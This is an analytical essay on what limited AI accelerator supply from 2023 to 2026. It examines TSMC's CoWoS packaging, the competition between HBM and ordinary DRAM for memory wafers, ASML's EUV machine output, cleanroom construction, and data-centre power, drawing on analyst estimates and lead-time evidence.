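Packaging is also simpler and cheaper to expand. A basic interposer has wiring but no transistors, so TSMC can make one in far fewer steps than a logic die and without the scarce EUV lithography machines that leading-edge chips require. TSMC plans to spend 70% to 80% of its 2026 budget ($42–51 billion) on advanced processes, and 10% to 20% ($6–13 billion) on advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined.

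Existing buildings also helped TSMC add packaging capacity faster. In 2023 it was already fitting packaging tools into its Taichung plant and had opened another packaging plant at Zhunan. A new building takes much longer. Shilov mentions a $2.9 billion packaging plant that TSMC announced in 2023 and that was rumoured to open only in 2027.

Faster packaging lines can expose other shortages. Wei said in July 2026 that testers had become scarce because some customers' products needed more testing. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) reported pressure on the supply of substrates, the bases that packages sit on.

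### Memory and the choice between HBM and ordinary DRAM

Memory makers use the same kind of wafer for HBM as for ordinary DRAM, the memory in phones, computers and servers. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expect HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026, to take nearly four times as much. HBM takes more because the vertical connections through each die take up space, and one bad die can spoil a whole stack.

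Suppose a memory maker's wafers could yield 100 units of ordinary DRAM. If each unit of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three units of ordinary DRAM, making 10 units of HBM displaces 30 units of ordinary DRAM and leaves 80 units of memory in total. If the ratio is four to one, it displaces 40 and leaves 70. More HBM therefore means less memory overall unless the maker adds capacity.

Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026) cites an estimate by the memory analyst Jim Handy that also puts the ratio at about three. The tracker adds that if HBM makes up 10% of output, it uses close to 30% of wafers. The exact share is 25% at three to one and 31% at four to one. Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply that HBM made up about 9% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026, so it would need between 22% and 28% of wafers at those ratios.

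Each new accelerator also needs more memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra is due to have about four times as much as Rubin. AI servers need more ordinary DRAM too. Each CPU in Nvidia's new racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes, up from 512. AI buyers are therefore competing for both kinds of memory, and a memory maker that switches wafers to HBM to ease that shortage worsens the shortage of ordinary DRAM.

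Until recently, HBM's higher profit margins gave memory makers a reason to switch production to it from ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that this reason had temporarily disappeared, because ordinary DRAM had risen so much in price that its margins were close to or even above those on existing HBM contracts. Buyers who wanted more HBM would probably have to offer higher prices, and the effect might not show until the 2027 contracts.

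Weak sales of phones and computers free some memory capacity for HBM, but a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release ordinary DRAM bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The same wafers would make enough HBM for only 20% to 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected shipments to fall by 10% to 15% and thought that memory makers had already planned for it.

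Memory makers had their own reason for caution after the three largest lost heavily in the slump of 2023. All three cut production, and SK Hynix and Micron also cut investment. By 2026 memory makers were short of cleanroom space, according to Chiam and colleagues. Cleanrooms take years to build, so the 2023 cuts are a plausible cause of the shortage, but their effect on accelerator supply is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly HBM sales rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025, so the makers did not neglect HBM. Their caution more likely reduced the total DRAM capacity from which HBM had to draw.

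The evidence that memory was the binding constraint in 2025 is weaker than the evidence for packaging. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales fell from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, which would be surprising if HBM supply was limiting all accelerator production. Product changes and early buying by customers may explain the dip, and Epoch AI is more confident in its annual totals than its quarterly ones. Nvidia also held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to data-centre GPUs and assumes that the raw materials for them were mainly HBM. If so, Nvidia had about three weeks of the world's HBM output waiting for packaging. Some of that is normal working stock, but it suggests that packaging was the tighter limit for Nvidia at the time.

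Memory was a stronger candidate for the limit in 2026. In July Wei told analysts that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer products. He also said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68%. Margins that high, in a business that had lost money three years earlier, suggest a severe shortage lasting into the second half of the year.

### Whether TSMC's caution caused the packaging shortage

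A packaging limit does not clear TSMC of holding back supply if it could have built more CoWoS lines when customers asked for them.

Foundry caution mostly cannot explain the shortage in 2023. If Liu was right that demand jumped suddenly, customers had not asked for the missing capacity early enough, and new tools take most of a year to arrive. In 2024, too, TSMC seems to have acted with more haste than caution. According to an October 2024 report reproduced by TechPowerUp, toolmakers' delivery schedules for 2025 were almost fully booked. TSMC had already placed orders for 2026.

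Some of that urgency seems to have faded in 2025. The same report forecast that TSMC would reach 80,000 CoWoS wafers a month that year, but the later estimates were 65,000 to 75,000. In June 2025 analysts at DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, wrote that weaker orders from Nvidia were slowing the expansion. They expected US export restrictions to cut sales to China sharply and thought a packaging shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely.

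A year later packaging was short again. The largest customer had reduced its orders, so this was not strictly foundry caution. But when a foundry builds only to current orders, its customers' hesitation leaves fewer chips for everyone a year later. Like TSMC, the analysts misjudged demand.

The financial argument for restraint is also weaker in packaging than in fabs. An idle packaging line costs TSMC far less than an idle fab, and if it has too few lines, it also loses sales of the wafers they would have packaged. Wafers are most of its business. Packaging earned slightly less than TSMC's average margin, according to the report on TechPowerUp, which gives TSMC some reason not to build spare lines. But it could have prepared for a boom fairly cheaply by overbuilding packaging, at least while accelerators used only a small share of its wafers.

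TSMC's purchasing may also have caused some delay. In July 2026 Chen reported that toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its packaging orders among them and feared late deliveries as a result.

### Packaging or wafers in 2026

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and called wafer production the main bottleneck. It argued that extra packaging lines would have been pointless without more N3 wafers to package.

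Wei gave a different account on TSMC's July call. When asked about EMIB, a rival packaging method from Intel, he said tight packaging supply was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed the alternative because it would help TSMC's wafer business grow, and later said packaging was still "in shortage mode".

If outside packaging would let TSMC sell more wafers, TSMC must have had some wafers to offer or been able to free some. Packaging was therefore the binding constraint for at least some customers. Wei had a reason to put it this way, since welcoming a competitor helps play down the threat from it. On the same call, he said that the gap between demand and supply for N3 and newer nodes was "very big". He would not say whether it exceeded the 30% to 50% that a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested.

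The two accounts are compatible, because TSMC could have been short of wafers for Rubin and short of packaging for Blackwell at the same time. Only N3 designs can use N3 wafers, but CoWoS lines package chips from both N3 and the N5 family. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells, which use the N5 family, than N3-based Rubins in 2026.

Moving wafers between customers may also have shifted the bottleneck to packaging. Phone chips don't use CoWoS, so every N3 wafer that goes to an accelerator maker instead of a phone maker adds to demand for it. If TSMC had sized its CoWoS lines for a certain number of accelerator wafers, a drop in phone orders would have left it with more wafers than it could package. TSMC's smartphone revenue did fall 4% in the second quarter of 2026, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20%.

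The limit can also differ between customers. TrendForce said in an April analysis that Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging, memory and substrate materials early, while Google's growth suffered because it was late to secure some components.

Later reports do not settle whether the packaging or the wafer shortage was worse. In June TrendForce relayed investors' estimates that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand and that the gap would narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. Liu had also put the shortfall at 20% in 2023, when TSMC had perhaps a seventh of the capacity. In October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* said that TSMC might raise packaging prices by up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed. Zeng had reported a wafer price rise of more than 5% in March. If wafer prices rose by well under 20%, the difference is consistent with a worse shortage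 in packaging, but TSMC may also want to bring packaging margins up to its average. According to 郑, Wei said in October that the gap in wafer supply was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Other companies have eased the packaging shortage somewhat. EMIB joins dies with small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. Chiam and colleagues say Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting it to different degrees. They also report that Nvidia used Amkor, an independent packaging company, for H200s bound for China. Zeng says ASE, the largest such company, has taken over some steps of the CoWoS process from TSMC.

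These companies had held back in 2023 for reasons much like TSMC's. Advanced packaging needed a lot of capital, and Shilov reported analysts' view that the risk was too high for the margins. A packaging failure ruins one chip in an ordinary processor, but in an accelerator it can destroy several logic dies and eight stacks of memory. By June 2026 the companies were expanding anyway. TrendForce put their new capacity for the year at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, nearly four times what TSMC itself had at the end of 2023.

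## The case that chipmaking tools, building time and power were the limit

Leading-edge wafer capacity is harder to add than packaging capacity because it requires new fabs, which take years to build, and scarce lithography machines, which come from one supplier. Some analysts therefore argue that if TSMC had expanded more aggressively, it would soon have reached limits that more spending could not remove. Even with more wafers, the finished accelerators might have sat unused for lack of data centers and electricity.

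If that is right, TSMC's caution cost the world little. The evidence varies a good deal by year and by input.

### EUV machines from 2023 to 2028

An EUV tool uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest layers of a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these tools. Nearly all of them are "low-NA" models. The few "high-NA" models print finer detail, but according to 张, TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030.

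| Year | EUV machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 52 | Shipments ASML expected in July 2023 |
| 2024 | 44 | Sales recorded, including 2 high-NA |
| 2025 | 48 | Sales recorded, including 4 high-NA |
| 2026 | about 65 | Planned low-NA capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned low-NA capacity, up 30% |
| 2028 | about 110 | Low-NA capacity if ASML adds another 30% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and those for 2026 to 2028 follow from plans ASML (2026) published in July. The 2023 figure is a forecast of shipments, so the drop in 2024 is approximate, but ASML's *2024 Financial performance section* confirms that low-NA sales fell that year. Unit counts understate the growth in capacity because newer models process more wafers an hour and ASML upgraded many older machines in customers' fabs.

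EUV machines were not scarce in 2023. In July of that year ASML lowered its forecast for EUV sales growth, mainly because customers' fabs weren't ready for the machines, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2023 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2023), a transcript of the company's earnings call. Supply problems affected only one or two machines. Chipmakers had large stocks of unsold chips and were running their existing lithography tools below capacity. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said this idle capacity would absorb early demand from AI and that he did not expect AI to add much to shipments in 2024. ASML was short of its older DUV (deep-ultraviolet) machines, but it linked that mostly to Chinese fabs making less advanced chips.

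Demand for EUV machines was also weak in 2024. That October, ASML cut its sales forecast for 2025. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said some logic chipmakers were introducing new nodes more slowly and delaying their purchases, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Bits&Chips linked the postponed EUV orders to troubles at Intel and Samsung. Some deliveries moved from 2025 to 2026, and ASML said it would slow its short-term investment to match the market, according to The Edge Malaysia (2024).

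TSMC could probably have bought more EUV machines in those years. ASML sold 44 in 2024, about eight fewer than it had expected to ship the year before, and two of its largest customers were putting off orders.

The shortage came later. ASML says its outlook strengthened in the last months of 2025, when makers of advanced logic and memory sped up their expansion plans. Early in 2026 it forecast sales of €34–39 billion for the year. By October it had raised the forecast to €44–45 billion, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). That is already the bottom of the range ASML had set for 2030. In October ASML also said that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028. Some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

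ASML had some room to increase production. Hsiao's *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026) reported that the company expected to make both 30% increases without building new cleanrooms. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* describes the methods: shortening tests, converting research space to production, and working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks. ASML also began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

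Like TSMC, ASML held back before becoming more ambitious in 2026. In 2025 it spent €1.57 billion on property, plant and equipment, 24% less than in 2024, and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders.

### Patel's ceiling for 2030

In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel estimated how many AI chips the world's EUV machines could support. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, so his figures aren't independent of those of Chiam and colleagues. He starts from a data centre whose Nvidia Rubin servers draw one gigawatt, not counting cooling and other losses. Their chips require about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers.

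An EUV machine exposes a wafer one layer at a time, and exposing the whole wafer once is called a pass. The table shows Patel's steps, with the arithmetic checked.

| Step | Patel's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for the N3 wafers | 1.1 million | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million |
| Passes for everything | about 2 million | Leaves 0.9 million for N5 and DRAM, or about 5 per wafer |
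| Passes per machine per year | not stated | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime = about 591,000 |
| Machines to supply one gigawatt a year | 3.5 | 2 million ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 |
| Machines in the world in 2030 | 700 | 250–300 already installed + about 430 = 680–730 |
| AI chips per year in 2030 | 200 gigawatts | 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 |

The total of 430 new machines comes from adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and steadily more each year, up to 100 in 2030. The arithmetic is right, apart from small rounding differences. The inputs are less certain, because Patel does not say how many EUV layers he assumes for N5 or DRAM, and those layers account for nearly half of the passes.

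The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Ceiling in 2030, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| AI gets half of all EUV capacity | 100 |
| Machines process 50% more wafers an hour on average | 300 |
| Only machines delivered by the end of 2029 count | 165–180 |
| ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and in each later year | 210–220 |
| ASML's output grows by 30% every year until 2030 | 240–255 |

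The 200-gigawatt estimate depends most on AI's share of capacity and the speed of the machines. Patel says phones and computers will take some of the capacity. He also leaves out improvements in speed for simplicity, although he expects the power of the machines' light source to double from 500 to 1,000 watts. These simplifications push the estimate in opposite directions, so it could be too high or too low.

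Much of the 2030 fleet already exists, which limits how much ASML's future output matters. Patel thought that even with very aggressive expansion, ASML would make only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, ASML was considering making about 110 in 2028. His forecast now looks too low, but correcting it raises the ceiling by only 5% to 10%, or by about a quarter if the 30% growth continues.

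The calculation also treats all EUV machines as one pool, but several companies own them and use them in different kinds of fab. Patel says a company can't quickly convert a logic fab to DRAM or a DRAM fab to logic. Gigawatts also measure electricity rather than computing, so AI compute can keep growing after the number of gigawatts stops growing if later chips do more work per watt.

Patel gives two reasons why ASML can't easily double its output. The first is that its machines are hard to make. Each contains about 18 curved mirrors, and Patel guesses that the German company Zeiss has fewer than a thousand specialists making the optics. ASML and its suppliers also depend on more than ten thousand other firms. The second reason is that these companies have not tried to expand much, because they don't believe the demand forecasts. Caution further up the supply chain therefore partly explains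 the limit on ASML's output.

If ASML could use more money, buyers could pay it far more with little effect on the cost of a data centre. Patel puts the cost of three and a half machines at about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data centre they supply. Yet Hsiao reported that TSMC was resisting ASML's planned price increases.

A possible way around the ceiling is to make AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines, which don't need EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects a large loss of performance. He says Blackwell has about 20 times Hopper's performance on some models at a given speed of response. But both chips use versions of N4, so the manufacturing process can't explain that gap. Better networking and chip design explain much of it, and designers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip.

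Patel expects EUV to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. By his ratio, the 250 to 300 EUV machines installed in early 2026 could have supported 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if AI had used all of them. He put the amount being added at 20 to 30 gigawatts. He names a different main limit for 2026 and 2027.

### Tools need a cleanroom

The limit is cleanroom space. A fab's air must be almost free of particles, and Patel says all of it is replaced every three seconds. ASML builds each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many loads, then reassembles and tests it over many months. Reassembly can't start until the cleanroom is ready, so a chipmaker that took delivery too early would have equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars sitting in crates.

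Chiam and colleagues also blamed cleanroom space for the N3 shortage. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some manufacturing steps to other fabs. Even so, they thought TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for two years.

TSMC's building schedule fits that estimate. According to 张, the first of its additional N3 fabs, in Tainan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027. The second Arizona fab should follow in the third quarter, slightly earlier than planned. A fab in Japan and another in Tainan should follow in 2028. None of these fabs could add wafers in 2026.

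Toolmakers also had to wait for their customers' buildings. Patel said Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make much of the other equipment in a fab, were expanding their output, but chipmakers had nowhere to put the tools. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reported that ASML's managers said the readiness of customers' fabs was one of the main influences on near-term deliveries.

The same difficulty delayed EUV deliveries in 2023. Wennink said then that only a few places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, had workers with the skills to build a €20 billion fab, while chipmakers were trying to build them in many countries at once. He put the typical delay at a few months or a quarter. That is short compared with the two or three years it takes to build a fab, so a shortage of builders cannot explain much of the gap in 2026.

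Patel also expects the memory makers' shortage of cleanroom space to last, with little new space until late 2027 or 2028. He says they built no new fabs for three or four years and didn't start building until three to six months after prices rose. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips to get space sooner. TSMC could not have removed this limit by spending more on its own fabs, although larger orders from its customers might have persuaded memory makers to build earlier.

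For logic wafers, however, limited cleanroom space is weak evidence against the claim that TSMC was cautious, because TSMC decides when to start building its fabs. Construction time explains why the company could not fix the shortage once it appeared, but not why it hadn't started more fabs in 2023 or 2024.

TSMC could also have built more cleanrooms in advance and left them empty until demand was clearer. This would have been less risky than building complete fabs because the heaviest depreciation comes from the tools, although the empty buildings would still have cost money. It would have saved only part of the wait, since volume production at the second Arizona fab comes at least 18 months after the building is finished.

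### TSMC's late forecasts to its toolmakers

In September 2026 Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, told the trade show SEMICON Taiwan that the company's forecast of its equipment needs had nearly doubled within months. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that the forecast for 2026 rose to 1.5 times its end-of-2025 level in the first quarter and 1.9 times that level in July. Hou said TSMC was building nearly 20 fabs at once, four to five times its usual number, and that its suppliers were short of workers and tools.

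Toolmakers had little chance to prepare. Wennink said in 2023 that lead times in ASML's supply chain ran from 12 to 18 months. A supplier that relied on TSMC's forecast from the end of 2025 would have planned for only about half of what TSMC wanted by July.

The 90% increase is much larger than the rise in TSMC's planned capex, the midpoint of which went up by only 15% between January and July 2026, from $54 billion to $62 billion. Either some of the extra equipment must be for delivery or payment after 2026, or TSMC wanted more tools than it expected to get. The 90% therefore probably overstates how much more TSMC could have installed in 2026 if the tools had been available.

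TSMC's public statements on tool supply also changed. In July Huang told analysts that TSMC worked with toolmakers well in advance and did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. In October, according to 张, he repeated that TSMC worked with its suppliers early, but added that equipment was in tight supply. ASML had announced the day before that its output would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

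Both of Huang's statements can be true. If TSMC plans around the tools it can get, it will see no bottleneck to those plans, even if it would build more with a larger supply. A tight supply of tools may also help explain why TSMC left its capex budget unchanged in October while raising its revenue forecast. Its capex fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third. Late tool deliveries could have caused the drop, but so could the ordinary timing of payments.

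If tools are short because buyers ordered them late, the shortage is partly a result of the buyers' caution. Patel describes how doubt builds up along the supply chain. Each company allows for exaggerated forecasts by planning for somewhat less than its customers say they need. Suppose AI developers need 100 units of computing, and Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each plan for 15% less than the company before them. ASML then builds enough machines for only 61 units.

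TSMC is not solely responsible for this. When ASML slowed its investment in 2024, demand from carmakers and the phone and PC markets was recovering slowly, and Intel and Samsung were delaying orders. Larger orders from TSMC might have made up for some of that, but ASML would still have had to judge whether they would last. Toolmakers have reason to be wary of a sudden rush of orders. AsiaAI.FYI warns that chipmakers may order too much during a shortage and leave equipment makers with a glut if AI demand slows.

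Chipmakers also need the same tools for several nodes. TSMC expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027 while equipping new N3 fabs. According to 박, TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. A company that had ordered more machines in 2024, when rivals were postponing theirs, would have been better placed if it had also started the buildings to hold them.

### Power and finished data centres

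The best-known evidence that a lack of power left accelerators unused comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in, and that his problem at that moment was a shortage of finished buildings with power rather than of chips.

Patel described similar delays in March 2026, saying that some cloud companies were bringing less capacity online than they had promised because their data centres were late. He named Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but did not say how much capacity was late or how often electricity was the reason. Installation can cause delays too. Some cloud companies take six months to get their GPUs running, and about 15% of newly installed Blackwells need attention, from plugging them in again to sending them back.

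Other buyers were short of chips. Patel says Google could not get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centres and had to install many Nvidia GPUs as well. The cloud customer that Wei quoted in January 2026 had power and wanted chips.

Two companies can be short of different things. Suppose one has 100,000 accelerators but power for only 80,000, while another has power for 100,000 but only 70,000 accelerators. The first would correctly report a power shortage and the second a chip shortage. Another 10,000 accelerators would sit idle at the first company, but the second could use them immediately. Nadella's remark therefore shows that extra chips would not have helped Microsoft at that moment, but not that the world had enough of them.

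It does show that extra wafers would have been worth less in late 2025 than total demand for accelerators suggests. If much of the extra supply had gone to companies in Microsoft's position, it would have added to the stock of unused chips until their buildings were ready. That wait can be fairly short, since Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build and that Amazon has built one in eight months. A missing fab can hold back supply for years, which is longer than the months of use lost when a chip arrives too early.

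TSMC already allowed for such limits in its planning. In October 2026 it said it had also sent its own teams to check the progress of US data centres and their power supply. According to 张, the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. 박 reports that even after allowing for these limits, TSMC found more demand than it could supply.

This is useful evidence, though TSMC has an interest in the answer. Asian chip shares were falling sharply that day, partly over doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for their data centres, and TSMC wanted to reassure investors. But it also had good reason to check carefully, because it was committing tens of billions of dollars to fabs that would stand idle if the checks were wrong. TSMC did not publish the details. The checks cover only the United States, where Patel says more than 70% of AI data centres are. They also concern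 sites under way in 2026, so they can't show whether power was short in 2024 or 2025.

Patel argues that power will not be the main limit later in the decade, because buyers can get it in many ways. Three companies make the large combined-cycle gas turbines that generate electricity most efficiently, and the interviewer, citing an earlier SemiAnalysis article, put their combined capacity at about 60 gigawatts a year. Patel says power plants must supply 20% to 30% more than the servers use, so 200 gigawatts of AI chips would need 240 to 260 gigawatts. Even if every large turbine went to AI, they would cover only about a quarter of that.

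He expects other sources to fill the gap, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. He says 16 companies make gas-powered equipment and that data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. By the end of the decade, he expects about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own power supply instead of relying on the grid.

These sources cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running an accelerator. Patel says generating equipment could cost $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle turbine, and still add only a few cents to the hourly cost of a GPU. A rough calculation supports his estimate. If each GPU needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the more expensive equipment adds $3,000 per GPU, or about 7 cents an hour over five years of continuous use. Patel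 puts the total cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour, so the increase is about 5%.

The existing grid could also supply more power. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest days of summer, and some of it sits idle for most of the year. Patel estimates that using batteries and backup plants to cover those peaks could free about 20% of the US grid's capacity, or roughly 200 gigawatts. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

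Patel's case is stronger on cost than on timing. Generating equipment that has been ordered still has to be delivered, and data-centre developers may be ordering from several suppliers at once, much as chip designers may overstate their needs to TSMC. His argument also concerns what companies can build by 2030, so it is compatible with a serious shortage of powered buildings in late 2025. He counts power and data centres among the earlier bottlenecks.

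Labour could slow construction even if the equipment arrives. The interviewer said about 5,000 people had worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and he put the number of US electricians at 800,000. Patel agrees that labour is a very large constraint. He expects companies to ease this by having factories, mostly in Asia, assemble whole rows of servers with power and cooling already connected. He warns, though, that the first companies to switch may face delays.

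## What lead times, prices, allocation and shipments show for each year from 2023 to 2026

Every input discussed so far ran short at some point between 2023 and 2026. Waiting times, prices, allocation and sales help to date those shortages. But most of these measures show only that buyers wanted more accelerators, not what limited the supply.

### How to read the signals

The lead time is how long a buyer waits between ordering an accelerator and receiving it. In a steady queue,

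lead time = accelerators already on order ÷ monthly output

If customers have 300,000 accelerators on order and suppliers make 30,000 a month, a new buyer waits ten months. The wait is the same whether wafers, packaging or memory limits output. It halves if output doubles or if customers cancel half their orders. Suppliers allow for planned expansion when they quote a wait, so the quoted wait can fall before a new line opens.

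Utilisation is more specific, because a half-empty fab can't be limiting the supply of chips it can make. A full fab is weaker evidence of a limit on AI chips, because it may be full of phone chips that the foundry could postpone. TSMC doesn't publish utilisation for each node, so outsiders infer it from revenue, managers' remarks and their own models.

Wafer prices are weak evidence of how scarce wafers are, because TSMC charges less than the market would bear. Its prices may rise only modestly during a severe shortage. Memory makers raise their prices steeply in a shortage, so comparing the two price rises is a poor way to tell which input is scarcer.

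The clearest sign of a wafer shortage is a phone maker that wants leading-edge wafers and can't get them. Phone chips need neither CoWoS packaging nor HBM, so a shortage of those couldn't be the cause. But a phone maker may also buy fewer wafers because its phones are selling badly, and outsiders can't always tell which has happened.

The rental price of a GPU covers the chip, its building and its electricity. A rise in rental prices shows that working AI compute is scarce, but the cause could be a shortage of chips or of places to put them. Total shipments measure how much supply grew, and are the weakest evidence of what caused the scarcity.

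### 2023: long waits while other chips sold poorly

In 2023 almost every buyer wanted Nvidia's H100. The bank UBS estimated the wait at 8 to 11 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*.

Much of the chip industry was in a slump at the time. In October 2022, TSMC warned investors that its N7 lines would be less busy than in the previous three years because phone and PC makers were cutting orders. N7's share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 27% in 2022 to 19% in 2023. Total revenue also fell, so N7 revenue dropped by roughly a third.

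Idle N7 lines were little help to buyers of the H100, which TSMC makes on a version of N4. Nvidia's previous GPU, the A100, does use N7, but it also needs CoWoS packaging and HBM, so spare N7 wafers alone were not enough to make more A100s.

Evidence of slack is less clear for the N5 family, which includes N4. Its share of wafer revenue rose from 26% to 33%, which means its revenue grew by about 15% during the slump. Some of that growth came from AI chips and some from phone and PC makers moving to newer processes. Weak phone and PC sales probably left some room on these lines, but the revenue figures don't prove it.

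Better evidence is that H100s needed few wafers. Each H100 has one logic die, so with the yields in the earlier example, a wafer gives about 41 H100s. A million more H100s would have taken about 24,000 wafers over a year, which is about a sixth of TSMC's N3 and N5 output for a single month in early 2024. TSMC could have found that many wafers even if its lines were full.

Packaging a million H100s would have been harder. That is several times the number customers could have added by outbidding other users of CoWoS, because accelerators already used most of the capacity. Both this arithmetic and the state of the phone market are consistent with Liu's statement that the shortage was in CoWoS.

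### 2024: the H100 queue shrinks and demand moves to the next chip

By February 2024 UBS had cut its estimate of the H100 wait to three or four months. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's supply chain has 'massive improvement' in AI GPU deliveries* attributed the change to Nvidia and TSMC greatly expanding CoWoS capacity.

Extra packaging capacity can explain only part of such a fast fall in lead times. If the backlog of orders had stayed the same, cutting the wait from about nine and a half months to three and a half would have required 2.7 times as much output. TSMC took all of 2024 to increase its CoWoS capacity by about that much. Nvidia's quoted waits may have allowed for the coming expansion, but the backlog probably shrank too.

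There are signs that it did. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) reported that some customers who had bought large numbers of H100s were starting to resell them, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were making them easier to rent. A company that can rent a GPU immediately has less reason to stay in a queue. Tom's Hardware also suggested that US restrictions on sales to China might have freed some supply. In October 2023 the United States blocked exports of the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers that uses the same die.

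The wait fell again in the spring, to between 8 and 12 weeks, according to Terence Liao, who ran Dell's business in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*). This wait was little longer than the roughly 8 weeks needed to package, test and ship an accelerator, so almost no queue remained. Liao said demand was still very high and companies were buying AI servers in place of ordinary ones.

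Nvidia's own account in February differed. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had to explain on an earnings call that the company divided its chips among customers "fairly". The two accounts are compatible when the products are considered separately. The H100 was becoming easier to buy as large customers turned to its successors, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the same call that she expected the next generation of products to be in short supply.

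Those successors needed more packaging. A Blackwell GPU joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so it takes up much more of a CoWoS wafer than an H100. Blackwell was also late because Nvidia had to change the chip's design in 2024 to raise its yield, so no amount of extra wafers and packaging would have met all of that year's demand for it.

Packaging remains the best explanation for the limited supply of AI compute in 2024 as a whole. Waits for H100s shortened partly because CoWoS capacity grew, and TSMC was still ordering more packaging tools in the autumn. The case is a little weaker than for 2023 because HBM supply was also growing from a small base, and lead times don't show whether memory or packaging was the constraint.

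### 2025: a large backlog and the first signs of a wafer shortage

After meeting Nvidia's managers in October 2024, Morgan Stanley's analysts said that Blackwell was sold out for the next 12 months. A year later Huang said that Nvidia expected about $500 billion in sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through the end of 2026, including chips it had already shipped.

A backlog that size shows strong demand, but it is a poor measure of a shortage because it includes orders for chips that customers did not want until the following year. If a cloud company orders GPUs 18 months ahead so that they arrive when its building is ready, the backlog grows even though nobody is waiting longer than planned.

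Utilisation for 2025 also has to be inferred from indirect evidence. N3 still mainly served consumer products, and Patel says the vast majority of its output went to Apple that year. Nvidia's accelerators, by far the largest group, still used the N5 family. By early January 2026 the B300, a Blackwell chip, accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A shortage of N3 wafers could not have held back sales of these chips.

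Google's experience helps date the change. Patel says that in the third quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis saw planned TPU production rise several times within six weeks. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC. Much of it was for Anthropic, which bought about a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Demand for Google's own AI products then grew rapidly, and Google asked TSMC for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps provide another 5% to 10% for 2026.

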